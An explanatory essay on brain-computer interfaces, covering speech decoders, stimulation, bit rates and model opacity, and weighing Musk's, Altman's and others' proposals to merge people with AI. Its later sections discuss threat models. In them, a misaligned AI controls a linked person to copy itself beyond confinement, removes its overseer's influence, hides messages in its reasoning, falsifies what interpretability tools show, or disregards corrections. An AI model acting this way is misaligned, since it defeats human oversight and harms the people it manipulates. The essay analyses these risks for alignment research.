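# Brain-computer interfaces as a way to cooperate with AI and to understand opaque AI systems

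## What brain-computer interfaces are and what makes an AI system opaque

A brain-computer interface (BCI), also called a brain-machine interface, is a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain on a computer's instructions, or does both. Researchers have built BCIs mainly for people with paralysis, who use them to type, speak through a synthetic voice or move a cursor. In recent years, some technologists have proposed using BCIs to link people to advanced AI closely enough that they can keep up with it. They include Elon Musk, co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI.

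*Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017) found no consensus on what counts as a brain-computer interface. Some researchers include devices that only stimulate, such as the cochlear implants that give deaf people a form of hearing, and others do not. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, adopts a definition that covers both recording from the brain and stimulating it. The difference matters because recording ("reading") and stimulation ("writing") use different techniques and are at very different stages of development, and a plan to join people with AI would probably need both.

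### From a spike to a word

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a pulse in which the voltage across its membrane jumps and falls back within about a millisecond. An electrode in the fluid beside the cell picks up a faint trace of it. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts the peak of this trace at 0.1 to 1.0 millivolts right next to the cell, and the signal shrinks to about a third of its size every 28 micrometres or so. A half-millivolt spike is therefore about 14 microvolts a tenth of a millimetre away, where it starts to get lost among the signals of other cells, so recording single spikes requires an electrode inside the brain.

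*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used by a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Strangers can no longer understand his speech. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the strip of cortex that controls his speech muscles. When he tries to say a word, the equipment samples the voltage on each electrode 30,000 times a second. A filter keeps the frequencies between 250 and 5,000 hertz, and software registers a spike whenever the voltage drops below −4.5 times its typical (root-mean-square) size on that electrode.

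The threshold for detecting spikes is a compromise, because a low one lets in noise and a high one misses small spikes. It is usually set between 3 and 5 times the standard deviation of the noise (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015, *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*). Spike sorting is the further step of working out which neuron fired which spike. The speech system skips this step and counts the threshold crossings on each electrode. These counts and the power of the filtered signal together make 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

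Those numbers go into the decoder, a trained neural network. Every 80 milliseconds it outputs a probability for each of 39 English phonemes (speech sounds, such as the three in "cat"), for silence, and for a blank symbol that helps align the sounds with time. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both the phoneme probabilities and the statistics of English. Words appear on the screen as he tries to speak. When he finishes, a large language model rescores the candidate sentences, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read the highest-scoring one aloud.

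Very little of the recorded data remains at the end of this process. Each second, the 256 electrodes yield about 7.7 million voltage samples. The software reduces these to 25,600 numbers, the network reduces those to about 500 probabilities, and the language model turns the probabilities into roughly one word.

A device like the man's reads commands on their way to the speech muscles, not complete thoughts. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system of the same design, built for a woman with ALS. Using electrodes in an area that controls the face and tongue, the researchers could identify which of 50 words she was attempting with 94% accuracy. Accuracy was below 12% with electrodes in part of Broca's area, which textbooks long linked to the higher-level planning of speech. The decoder also tended to confuse sounds that the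 mouth makes in similar ways. Neither trial tested whether the method could reach an idea that the person has not begun to put into words.

The language model also shapes the output, so part of each sentence comes from the statistics of English and not from the person. In the woman's case, the network alone got about one phoneme in five wrong, and the language model corrected many of the errors. When Willett and colleagues reprocessed the same brain recordings with a better language model, the share of wrong words fell from 23.8% to 17.4%.

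### From a computer's output to a sensation

When a robot hand controlled by a person with a spinal cord injury touches a cup, a program can convert the reading from a fingertip sensor into a train of electrical pulses. Electrodes in the somatosensory cortex, the strip of brain that handles touch, deliver the pulses, and the person feels something on their own hand, even if that hand is paralysed and numb. *Advanced neuroprosthetic electrode design optimized by electromagnetic finite element simulation* traces the method from macaques in 2013 to people in 2016, and to a system in 2021 that let a person both steer a robot arm and feel its contacts.

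*Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews how electrodes in the cortex stimulate neurons with pulses of current. Each pulse has two opposite phases, usually the negative one first, so that no net charge builds up and harms the tissue. Studies of touch in people have used currents of 2 to 100 microamperes, about 200 microseconds per phase, at rates up to 300 pulses a second. More current or faster pulses generally feel stronger, and the choice of electrode determines where on the body the person feels them. An early rule related the current I to the distance r at which it excites neurons by I = kr², where k is a constant. By that rule, doubling the current increases the radius by about 41%. Later imaging showed that the current mostly excites axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, so the neurons that fire are scattered through the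 tissue rather than clustered in a ball around the tip.

The resulting feelings are crude sensations of numbness, tingling or pressure. *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* tested three people who still had some feeling in part of the hand and could therefore compare the artificial touch with a real press on the skin. A pattern that imitated natural nerve activity felt closer to the real press than a plain pattern did, but on only 32% of the electrodes. Researchers also lack a good measure of what their participants feel, since two people may use the same words for different experiences, as *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* explains. According to *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination*, it is still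 unclear how far apart two stimulation sites must be before they feel different.

Stimulation of the visual cortex produces spots of light in much the same way. Writing to the brain can also carry an arbitrary code. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys and rodents learned to treat a particular pattern of pulses as a signal and act on it, but they list no such studies in people. The speech implants do not write to the brain, as *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out. A person who uses one to talk to an AI program reads the reply on a screen or listens to it.

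### The main kinds of device

Devices that read brain activity differ in what they pick up, and getting more detail mostly requires surgery. The table draws on the comparison in *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), except for the ultrasound timing, which differs from theirs.

| Device | What it records | Spatial detail | Timing | Surgery |
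|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp electrodes (EEG) | Summed voltage of large areas of cortex | Centimetres | Milliseconds | None |
| Near-infrared light (fNIRS) | Oxygen in the blood | Centimetres | Seconds | None |
| Functional ultrasound | Blood flow | Micrometres | Fast images of a slow signal | Sensor outside the brain's membrane |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface (ECoG) | Summed voltage of many neurons | Millimetres | Milliseconds | Holes in the skull |
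| Electrodes in a blood vessel | Summed voltage of many neurons | Millimetres | Milliseconds | Catheter, skull stays closed |
| Electrodes inside the cortex | Spikes of single neurons, and summed voltage | 10–100 micrometres | Under a millisecond | Opening in the skull, electrodes pierce the brain |

Xu and colleagues list ultrasound as working at the level of milliseconds, but that can only be true of how fast it takes images, because blood responds slowly to nerve activity. Jain and colleagues report that the related signal tracked by magnetic resonance imaging peaks 3 to 6 seconds after neurons start firing. Near-infrared light is also limited by this slow blood response, and it reaches only a few centimetres deep.

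Scalp EEG is fast, but its signal is blurred because fluid, membrane, bone and skin weaken it on its way out. EEG devices therefore often rely on a few large, well-known responses. One is the P300, a bump in the voltage about 300 milliseconds after something rare or unexpected. Another is the error-related potential, which occurs within half a second of a person noticing a mistake and can be strong enough to detect from a single occurrence.

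Electrodes on the brain's surface avoid the blurring caused by the skull, but each one still records many neurons at once, about 500,000 according to Jain and colleagues. Doctors can place a device in a blood vessel using techniques they already use to treat strokes, but the patient then has to take anticoagulants long term, and the device can't be removed.

Electrodes in the cortex give the finest signal but require the most invasive surgery. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-hour operation on a man with ALS, in which surgeons made a 5 by 5 centimetre opening in his skull. Each array is 3.2 millimetres square and goes 1.5 millimetres into the cortex, and together the arrays record from an area of brain smaller than a fingernail. The wires come out through two connectors fixed to the skull.

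### Bit rate

To compare such devices, researchers use the bit rate: the information that a person conveys or takes in each second, after an allowance for errors. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For devices that let a person pick one target out of several, the standard measure is the Wolpaw formula, which *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* gives as

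bit rate = (1/T) × [log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))]

where N is the number of targets, P the probability of a correct pick and T the time per pick in seconds.

A screen might show 32 targets, the alphabet and six punctuation marks, each flickering at its own rate. Scalp electrodes over the visual cortex pick up the rhythm of whichever target the person attends to. If the system were always right, each pick would carry log₂32 = 5 bits. If it is right 90% of the time, the correction for errors adds two negative terms, 0.9 × log₂0.9 ≈ −0.14 and 0.1 × log₂(0.1/31) ≈ −0.83. That leaves 4.04 bits per pick, nearly a fifth less than with perfect accuracy. At 2 seconds per pick, the rate is about 2 bits a second.

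The formula assumes that all targets are equally likely and that all wrong picks are equally likely, but neither assumption holds for someone spelling English. It also gives positive rates for accuracy below chance. With four targets, a system that is always wrong still scores 0.42 bits per pick, because a wrong answer rules out one option. *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface* avoids this by setting the rate to zero at or below 25% accuracy.

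Bit rates depend on the task as well as the device. The man with ALS could steer a cursor by imagining hand movements, and on a grid of 196 small squares he reached 2.90 bits a second this way, against 0.80 with an eye tracker. On a grid of 36 larger squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.59 to 1.67. Bandwidth, the highest bit rate a connection can carry, is therefore hard to determine from any one test. The formula also doesn't account for meaning, so a yes or no counts as one bit whatever the question is about.

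### Why a neural network can be opaque

An AI model is opaque when the people who built it or use it can see its outputs but cannot readily explain why it produced them. Opacity is different from secrecy. Publishing a model ends its secrecy, but an opaque model remains opaque even to someone who has all its parameters.

A neural network consists of simple units. Each multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. A very small network might have two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. One unit computes x + y. Another computes x + y − 1, or gives 0 if that is negative. The network's output is the first value minus twice the second, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and otherwise 0. No single weight represents this rule. It comes from the combination, and a person can find it by hand because there are only four possible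 cases to check.

Card and colleagues' previous decoder had five layers of 768 units. The upper four layers hold about 14 million weights, by the usual count for that type of network, and the input is hundreds of numbers at every step, so nobody can test every possible input. A training program, not an engineer, set the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce errors on recorded sentences. The engineers can compute any output exactly, but they have no shorter explanation of why the decoder produced it. Large language models have billions of weights or more, and a single unit in them often plays a part in many unrelated computations.

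Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what happens inside a model. Willett and colleagues did a little of this on their own decoder. They searched for the pattern of brain activity that most raised the decoder's probability for each phoneme, then compared those patterns with measurements of how able-bodied speakers move their mouths. For consonants the two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. So the decoder groups sounds roughly by how the mouth makes them, though knowing this would not explain why it produced one particular wrong word.

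Opacity also makes it harder to align an AI system, meaning to make it pursue what the people responsible for it intend. A model may answer correctly in every test by a method that will later give wrong answers, and someone who sees only the answers cannot detect the flaw.

The man with ALS encounters a mild form of this problem every day. One decoded sentence, which he marked as mostly correct, was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". He could compare it with what he had meant to say, but nothing on the screen could show him why the decoder had produced "killer whales", and faster decoding would not have helped.

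Bandwidth is how much data can pass between a person and a machine in a given time, while understanding is what the person can then explain or predict, such as why the model gave a particular answer or what it will do with a new case. At 2 bits a second, sending those 14 million weights to a person, at 16 bits each, would take more than three and a half years. A link a million times faster would take about two minutes, but the person would then have the same numbers that the engineers already have on a disk. A fast link might still help if it carried something else, perhaps an explanation, or a signal that a brain could learn to use, as the monkeys and rodents learned to use theirs. Would such a link let a person understand an opaque model, or only exchange more data with it?

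## The proposals for joining people to advanced AI, and the arguments for and against them

Proposals for linking brains to AI have different purposes, and only some involve understanding the AI. In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long sorted the proposals into three groups, borrowing from an unpublished draft by Anders Sandberg and a co-author. Enhancement proposals would use a BCI to make people more capable, for example by giving them a new sense. Merge proposals would join people and AI into one system. Alignment-aid proposals would use a BCI to supply data about how people think and what they value, so that developers can train AI systems to behave as people intend.

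According to Long, enhancement and merging would probably need devices that both read from the brain and write to it, as well as breakthroughs in materials and implant surgery. He thought that using an interface to help align AI might need only reading, perhaps with existing devices that require no surgery, but he was unsure how detailed the recordings would have to be. Musk and Altman have mostly argued for merging.

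### Musk's case for a faster link

In a 2017 speech in Dubai, Musk suggested that a high-bandwidth interface might solve both the "control problem" and the "usefulness problem". The control problem is how people can keep a more intelligent AI doing what they intend, and the usefulness problem is what people could still contribute once such an AI exists. The remark appears in *Киборги уже существуют*, a Russian article in Kommersant that collects his statements.

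Musk explained the control argument most fully to the blogger Tim Urban, who wrote the 2017 Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk told Urban that people typing on phones send information so slowly that an AI that had to wait for them would end up acting without them. The more the AI is "other", he said, "the more likely it is to turn on us". He argued that a fast enough link would make the AI a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system (older brain structures involved in emotion and drives) and the cortex. Urban gives the example of a person who solves a problem with the AI's help and thinks "I got it" rather than "my AI got it".

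As premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people, and nobody can stop its development.
2. An AI that is separate from people is more likely to act against them.
3. The slower the link between people and the AI, the more separate it is.
4. BCIs can make the link faster by orders of magnitude.

So building fast BCIs before AI gets too far ahead would make AI less likely to act against people.

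The argument uses "separate" in two senses. In premise 2 it has to mean having different goals, because those are what would bring an AI into conflict with people. In premise 3 it means exchanging little information. Two rival traders can exchange information all day without coming to want the same thing, so the argument also has to assume that fast exchange brings goals together.

Musk supports that premise with an analogy in which the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. Much of what the cortex does serves drives such as hunger. But the cortex and limbic system evolved together in one body and neither survives without the other, while the AI that Urban describes would run in the cloud. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, also calls the analogy leaky, because neither part of the brain is much like a more intelligent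 optimiser with different goals.

Even if the analogy holds, it gives little reason to expect that merging with AI would help people understand it. It puts the person in the position of the limbic system, which gets what it craves without following the cortex's reasoning. Urban wrote that people would understand AI because they were integrated with it, but he did not explain how. He also admitted that he could grasp the idea of an AI being part of him only for moments at a time.

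The argument also has a political side. Musk imagined billions of human-AI pairs making decisions collectively, so that no single person or system could dominate the rest. This would work only if each person's AI did what that person wanted, which means the AI would already have to be aligned.

Musk's latest wording puts more weight on usefulness. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said on 23 September 2026 that even an AI that was friendly and willing to serve people would exchange information with them too slowly. He put peak human bandwidth at about 100 bits a second and communication between computers at trillions. He said that anything that helps people communicate faster would improve the alignment between people and machines, and that otherwise an AI talking to people would be like people talking to trees.

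This version assumes the AI is already friendly, so it can't be an argument that the link would make it friendly. Musk seems to be using "alignment" here to mean something closer to mutual intelligibility. Some BCI research uses the word in a similar way. *Neural computations for brain machine interface applications* (Kang, Khorasani and colleagues, 2023) treats the user and the decoder as two learners that adapt to each other, and proposes building models of human cognition into the decoder so that it infers the user's intention more accurately. That would reduce misunderstandings, but it wouldn't determine what the AI does with the user's intention, which it could use to deceive them.

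The numbers also weaken Musk's argument. A computer at a trillion bits a second is ten billion times faster than a person at 100 bits a second. A link that made people a million times faster would still leave them ten thousand times slower than the computer.

Musk sounded less hopeful about control in an interview with Walter Isaacson, recorded on 6 August 2026 and broadcast on 20 October. According to the Hong Kong news report *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類* (HK01), he found it hard to imagine people controlling digital intelligence a million times greater in total than biological intelligence, any more than chimpanzees could command people. He hoped instead that a truth-seeking and curious AI would prefer to see humanity flourish. On that view, people's safety depends on what the AI is like. A supporter of merging with AI could reply that merged people would no longer be in the chimpanzees'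 position, but this again assumes that the AI half serves the human half.

### Altman's merge and OpenAI's investment

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman used the word "merge" much more loosely. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He thought it could continue with electrodes in the brain, or with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

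Altman argues that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He says two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be. A merge would make humans and AI one team whose members care about each other's well-being, so he calls it "probably our best-case scenario".

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that merging with AI would put people on the same team as it. Altman's own examples count against this. He wrote that no single person still understands the algorithms behind phones and feeds, and that they optimize for what their creators told them to, in ways no human could have worked out. He also said he had become extremely addicted to the internet. So years of close contact with an opaque system had changed his behaviour without helping him understand the system or giving him a share in its goals. However, Altman didn't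 claim that the present merge was a good one, and he wrote that people still had to work out what a successful merge would look like.

The argument also depends on AI seeking dominance. If developers can build AI without that aim, the conflict never starts, and people don't need to merge with AI to avoid it. If they can't, people would be merging with a system that seeks dominance over them.

The term is no clearer now. *The Merge*, Vance's 2026 cover story for LIFE magazine, describes it as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. The story presents Noland Arbaugh, who received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024, as a man with AI fused into his brain. By the same account, the implant reads signals from his motor cortex so that he can move a cursor. This has helped him greatly, as he used to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth, but it is a way of operating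 a computer rather than a merging of his intelligence with AI.

OpenAI's reasons for backing Merge Labs, a BCI company, are more modest than those in Altman's essay. *Investing in Merge Labs* (OpenAI, 15 January 2026) argues that technology becomes more powerful and useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express intent. BCIs would provide one, letting anyone interact with AI more naturally. AI would in turn speed up BCI research and interpret people's intent from "limited and noisy signals". Altman is a co-founder of Merge Labs in a personal capacity.

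OpenAI argued there that the link would make a better product, and assumed that the AI would carry out the intent it detects. It did not claim that the link would keep AI under control. The plan to interpret noisy signals also raises a problem, because the noisier the signal, the more the program has to fill in. A language model already does this in speech implants, but the user can at least spot a wrong word. If the program filled in part of a plan or a judgement, the user might find it much harder to tell which part was theirs.

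### Would a faster link make people more capable?

The best-known case against enhancement is in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that BCIs are unlikely to make people far more intelligent than they are now.

He argues partly on medical grounds that implants can cause infection and bleeding, electrodes can shift, and thinking can get worse. He cited a study in which people with Parkinson's disease who had deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. A severely disabled person may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit. Anders Sandberg similarly said in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* that he can upgrade his phone at a shop, but a neural upgrade would mean going to hospital to have something taken out of his brain. He thought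 the one compelling use so far was replacing functions that people had lost.

Bostrom's other arguments would hold even if surgery were perfectly safe. People can get most of the benefits of an implant by using an ordinary computer with their eyes and hands. By his figure, the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is highly specialised for finding meaning in them. Sending in more data would barely speed up thinking unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved. Those parts make up almost the whole brain, so the upgrade would amount to a "whole brain prosthesis", which is another name for human-level AI. Anyone who had such an AI could run it on a computer without surgery.

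Readers of the book have replied that electrodes on the surface of the brain should be safer than deep ones, and that medical use will pay for improvements. They also argue that there might be a period when engineers could imitate some parts of the brain and not others, when a hybrid of person and machine could outperform either alone. This last argument seems right, but it gives hybrids only a temporary advantage.

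A stronger reply is that the retina only handles incoming information. People send information out much more slowly, and Musk's complaint was mainly about output. Bostrom's argument leaves room for a device that reads the brain and lets people instruct computers faster. His argument is much harder to answer when the goal is to understand an opaque model, because the information then has to flow inward, and the eyes can already deliver far more than a person can interpret.

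*Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 newsletter post by mdserruya, supports Bostrom by comparing bonobos with humans. It argues that the two have effectively the same bandwidth, because their eyes, ears, hands and vocal range are much the same, and that they differ in what they can think because their brains are organised differently. Even a perfect Neuralink would therefore not let a bonobo think like a human. The comparison is good evidence that bandwidth alone doesn't make a mind more capable, but weaker evidence against Musk, who expects the extra capability to come from the connected AI. The post suggests adding a second, artificial set of brain-like circuits that would develop alongside the person's brain, which is quite close to Bostrom's prosthesis.

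### What merging would add to using a computer

Bostrom was writing about how capable such a system could be, not whether it would be aligned, and niplav wrote partly to address that second question. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, and assumes that an advanced AI is a maximiser, a system that picks whatever actions best achieve a fixed goal. Present-day models may not be maximisers.

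niplav could find no clear public explanation of what merging would consist of, and so worked out some possibilities, which differ in what the person contributes.

| The person contributes | How it might work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The AI presents possible outcomes, the BCI reads how desirable the person finds each one, and the AI looks for ways to reach the best | The brain may not store final goals separately from the means to them |
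| Thinking | People with BCIs take over the part of the AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning | The AI has to wait for the people |
| Decisions | The person can overrule the AI's choice of action | A misaligned AI does better without the overrule |

niplav's main objection is that these are mostly ways of interacting faster. A person at a keyboard can also rate outcomes, inspect a neural network or overrule a decision. If none of these makes an AI aligned when done slowly, doing them quickly won't help much.

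Another part of the objection is that if a BCI makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as fast or as capable. More generally, if the amount of AI work to be checked doubles every *d* years and a BCI multiplies a person's checking speed by *k*, the benefit lasts *d* × log₂*k* years. If the work doubles every year, a twofold gain lasts one year, a thousandfold gain about ten, and a millionfold gain about twenty.

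Urban raised a version of this worry with Musk, pointing out that people would still think far more slowly than computers. Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". The formula partly supports him, since ten extra years could matter a great deal if people used them to solve alignment by other means. The objection would also fail if links kept improving as fast as AI did. But the formula assumes that checking speeds up in proportion to the link, which is false if Bostrom is right about where the limit lies.

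A merged system also has a bottleneck, which shifts from the AI to the person as the AI improves. Once the AI is better at most of a task, the person holds the pair back, partly because people think more slowly and partly because someone has to translate the AI's increasingly alien concepts into human ones. Companies or governments that leave the person out could then outcompete those that don't, even if every AI involved were perfectly aligned.

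The slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which advocate getting BCIs to the public quickly, respond to this. They argue that as bandwidth rises, the silicon part of a person would become as powerful as the biological part and then much more powerful, and all of it would still be the person, just as a bicycle becomes part of its rider. But they also predict that the market and the risk from AI will push people from the combined system to a purely silicon one. This nearly concedes niplav's point, although the slides would count the remaining machine as a person.

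BCIs would also speed up AI development. People who build more powerful AI could use them just as well as people who try to make it safe, so niplav expects the gains to each side to roughly cancel out unless BCIs make people wiser as well as cleverer. A company that cared about alignment could avoid this by building a large lead in BCIs and supplying only alignment researchers. That looks unlikely at present. Musk told Isaacson that he takes part in AI development because he can't stop it, and OpenAI plans to work with Merge Labs on AI models for science.

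niplav ended up somewhat more favourable to BCI research than before, by a factor of perhaps 1.5, but still thought that interpretability research was a better use of the effort.

### What a misaligned AI could do with the link

Suppose the AI has a goal its human partner would object to. If the partner can change the AI's goals or block its actions, the AI will achieve less of its goal than it would alone. Removing the partner's influence is therefore useful for almost any goal the partner might interfere with. Alignment researchers call this a convergent instrumental strategy. niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned or isn't a maximiser.

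Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies in favor of merging with the intuition that anchoring an AI to human thoughts and desires might tie its aims to people's more strongly than having programmers write those aims in. Strad also questions whether a connected person could follow a superintelligent system's reasoning or would really control it. Nobody has yet described a mechanism that would tie the AI's aims to people's in this way. The closest candidate is in the first row of the table, where the AI works from the person's values. It succeeds only if the AI is trying to satisfy those values rather than to produce the signal that represents them.

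Safety plans often assume that people can confine an AI to computers and limit what it can do in the outside world. A link that can write to the brain makes this harder. niplav argues that an AI with write access to someone's nervous system could control that person and use them to start copies of itself on machines that are more powerful or have access to factories. Restricting the link to a few bits or one brain region would help less than one might expect, because the brain isn't neatly divided into modules and a disturbance in one area can spread. People also have a long evolutionary history of facing attempts to manipulate them through speech, but none of facing attacks on their neurons.

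Urban worried that a human hacker could exploit an implant too, changing someone's vote or making them want to do something terrible without their knowing. In his worst scenario, a terrorist organisation altered the thoughts of millions. This risk weakens his argument that billions of human-AI pairs would keep one another in check, because pairs that share a security flaw could all be compromised at once. Whoever designs and installs an implant also decides which parts of the brain it reads from and writes to, and a government could abuse that power without any hacking.

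Writing to the brain currently produces spots of light and crude touch sensations, which no one could use to take over a person. But a merge of the kind Musk described needs writing precise and rich enough to put thoughts in someone's mind, and that would also make a takeover possible. A read-only device avoids this particular danger, as niplav notes, though the AI might still learn more about human psychology from it.

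Musk wants the AI's contributions to feel like the person's own thoughts, which creates a further difficulty. A person can check advice they know came from a machine, but nothing would prompt them to check the same advice if they experienced it as their own idea. If the AI were misaligned, the merge would have removed one of the person's few defences.

### Brain data as training material

Alignment aid is the purpose that depends least on AI already being aligned, because it aims to help produce an aligned AI. Long got most of the ideas for it from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Developers have limited data about how people think, and a person who answered questions for half an hour while wearing a BCI would produce much more of it than one who only typed. The data might also be better, because it would show something of how the person reached an answer. That could help developers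 train models that reason in human-like ways, rather than models that reach the same answers through alien concepts. Hubinger wanted someone to estimate how much meaningful information the half-hour would yield after the noise was removed.

Developers could use brain recordings to train a model to imitate a person. In imitative amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model while answering hard questions. With a BCI, the model could learn to predict the person's brain activity as well as their words. Predicting all of that activity might be too difficult, and unnecessary, so Long suggested using only part of it. Developers could instead give the model the recordings as input and train it to produce only the words, though Hubinger thought this would be tricky to set up.

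A BCI could also give an AI more detailed feedback about what a person approves of. In a training scheme called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and the winner is rewarded. Other schemes ask a person to approve or reject what the AI does. A yes or no gives the AI very little information. Steven Byrnes, who researches how the brain bears on AI safety, suggested that a BCI might pick up several reactions at once, such as how funny, exciting or disgusting the person found something. Few people could accurately rate their reactions on fifteen separate scales. He also noted that some of the relevant brain structures, like the amygdala, lie deep in the brain.

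The last proposal concerns value learning, in which the AI works out what people want from evidence about them. The same behaviour can be explained in many ways. For example, someone who eats cake while on a diet may value the cake more than the diet, or may have given in to an impulse. Brain recordings might rule out some explanations, even if the brain contains no readable list of values. Long found it hard to say more, because neither neuroscience nor value-learning research had advanced far enough.

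Simpler methods might work as well as BCIs. People could rate answers from 1 to 10 instead of saying yes or no. Video, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance also give information about people's reactions, but the safety researchers Long spoke to knew of no work in their field that used them. One reason was that there was still so much to explore more cheaply with language. Developers would also have to match brain signals to feelings by showing people things and asking how they felt, so some of the errors in what people say would carry over into the BCI data.

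A reader of Long's proposal objected that more data about people might make some AI designs less safe. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the AI is uncertain what the person wants and uses the person's behaviour as evidence. It has a reason to accept corrections because they provide new information about the goal. Once it can predict the person accurately, corrections provide no new information, so it loses that reason. If it is confident in a slightly wrong model of what the person wants, it will carry on despite being corrected. The reader concluded that designers need principled reasons to expect more data to improve behaviour.

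These schemes would all help an AI understand people, but they would help people understand the AI only indirectly, if training on brain data produced models that think more like humans.

### Following an AI's reasoning in real time

niplav's case in favour of BCIs includes one proposal that does aim at understanding the AI. It concerns approval-directed systems, which take the actions that their overseer would approve of. A person connected to such a system through a BCI might be able to follow its reasoning as it happened and notice undesirable thoughts, such as an attempt to hide a message inside apparently innocent reasoning. With ordinary tools, the overseer might see only the finished result, or a record too long to read.

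This is probably the best argument for a fast link, because it identifies a task where speed could matter. If an AI produces 100,000 words of honest reasoning before it acts, a person reading 250 words a minute would take six hours and forty minutes to finish. A link that let them absorb it ten times faster would cut that to forty minutes, so an overseer who had only an hour could still make an informed decision.

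But the example assumes that the reasoning is already in words and that the words are true. With an opaque model, interpretability research would have to translate the computations into human concepts before a BCI could help, and the BCI could only deliver the results. niplav suggests that faster interaction and sharper thinking might speed up that research. This is plausible, but it is the same constant-factor benefit as before.

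The translation could also be misleading. niplav describes an AI that understands human psychology and its overseers' inspection tools, and changes its own weights so that the tools display something manipulative, such as false signs that it is suffering because people have confined it. This would work through a screen as well as through an implant, so a read-only BCI would not protect against it. A faster link would give the overseer more misleading information in less time.

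So the proposal needs either an AI aligned enough not to falsify its reasoning or interpretability tools good enough to detect when it does. It also needs a person who can take in an explanation faster than they could read it.

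## Calculations of how fast people and devices can exchange information

A faster link would help a person absorb an AI's explanation only if the slow part is getting information into the brain rather than processing it there. Estimates of how fast people take in and give out information are evidence on this question. The physics of implants limits how fast a link engineers could build.

### The information rate of human behaviour

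In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits a second. They took tasks with a clear criterion of success, worked out how many different outcomes a person could have produced, and divided the base-2 logarithm of that number by the time taken.

Their main example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist conveys 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters, which suggests they normally rely on this predictability. The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, because a harder press doesn't change the text. Most people type more slowly. Zimmer (2024) reported in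 the New York Times that people in one study averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

Tasks that separate perception from movement give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in 65/5.5 ≈ 12 bits a second. Competitors spend about as long looking as turning, so slow hands don't seem to be the main limit.

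| Task | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The estimates, all from Zheng and Meister's survey, differ by a factor of ten, partly because the methods differ. People don't speak three times faster than others can listen, so the gap between 13 bits a second for listening and 39 for speaking must mostly reflect how much researchers discounted for predictable language. If a person reads 250 words a minute and each character carries 1 bit, as in the typing example, reading comes to about 21 bits a second rather than 28 to 45. All the figures are below the 100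 bits a second that Musk gave as the human peak.

Cones, the cells in the eye that detect light in daytime, can each transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye. If each fires 50 times a second and each spike carries 2 bits, together they carry 100 million bits a second. This is ten times Bostrom's figure for the retina, but it is an upper limit that assumes unusually strong stimulation. The rate falls by a factor of about a hundred million between the cones and the typist's fingers, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained why.

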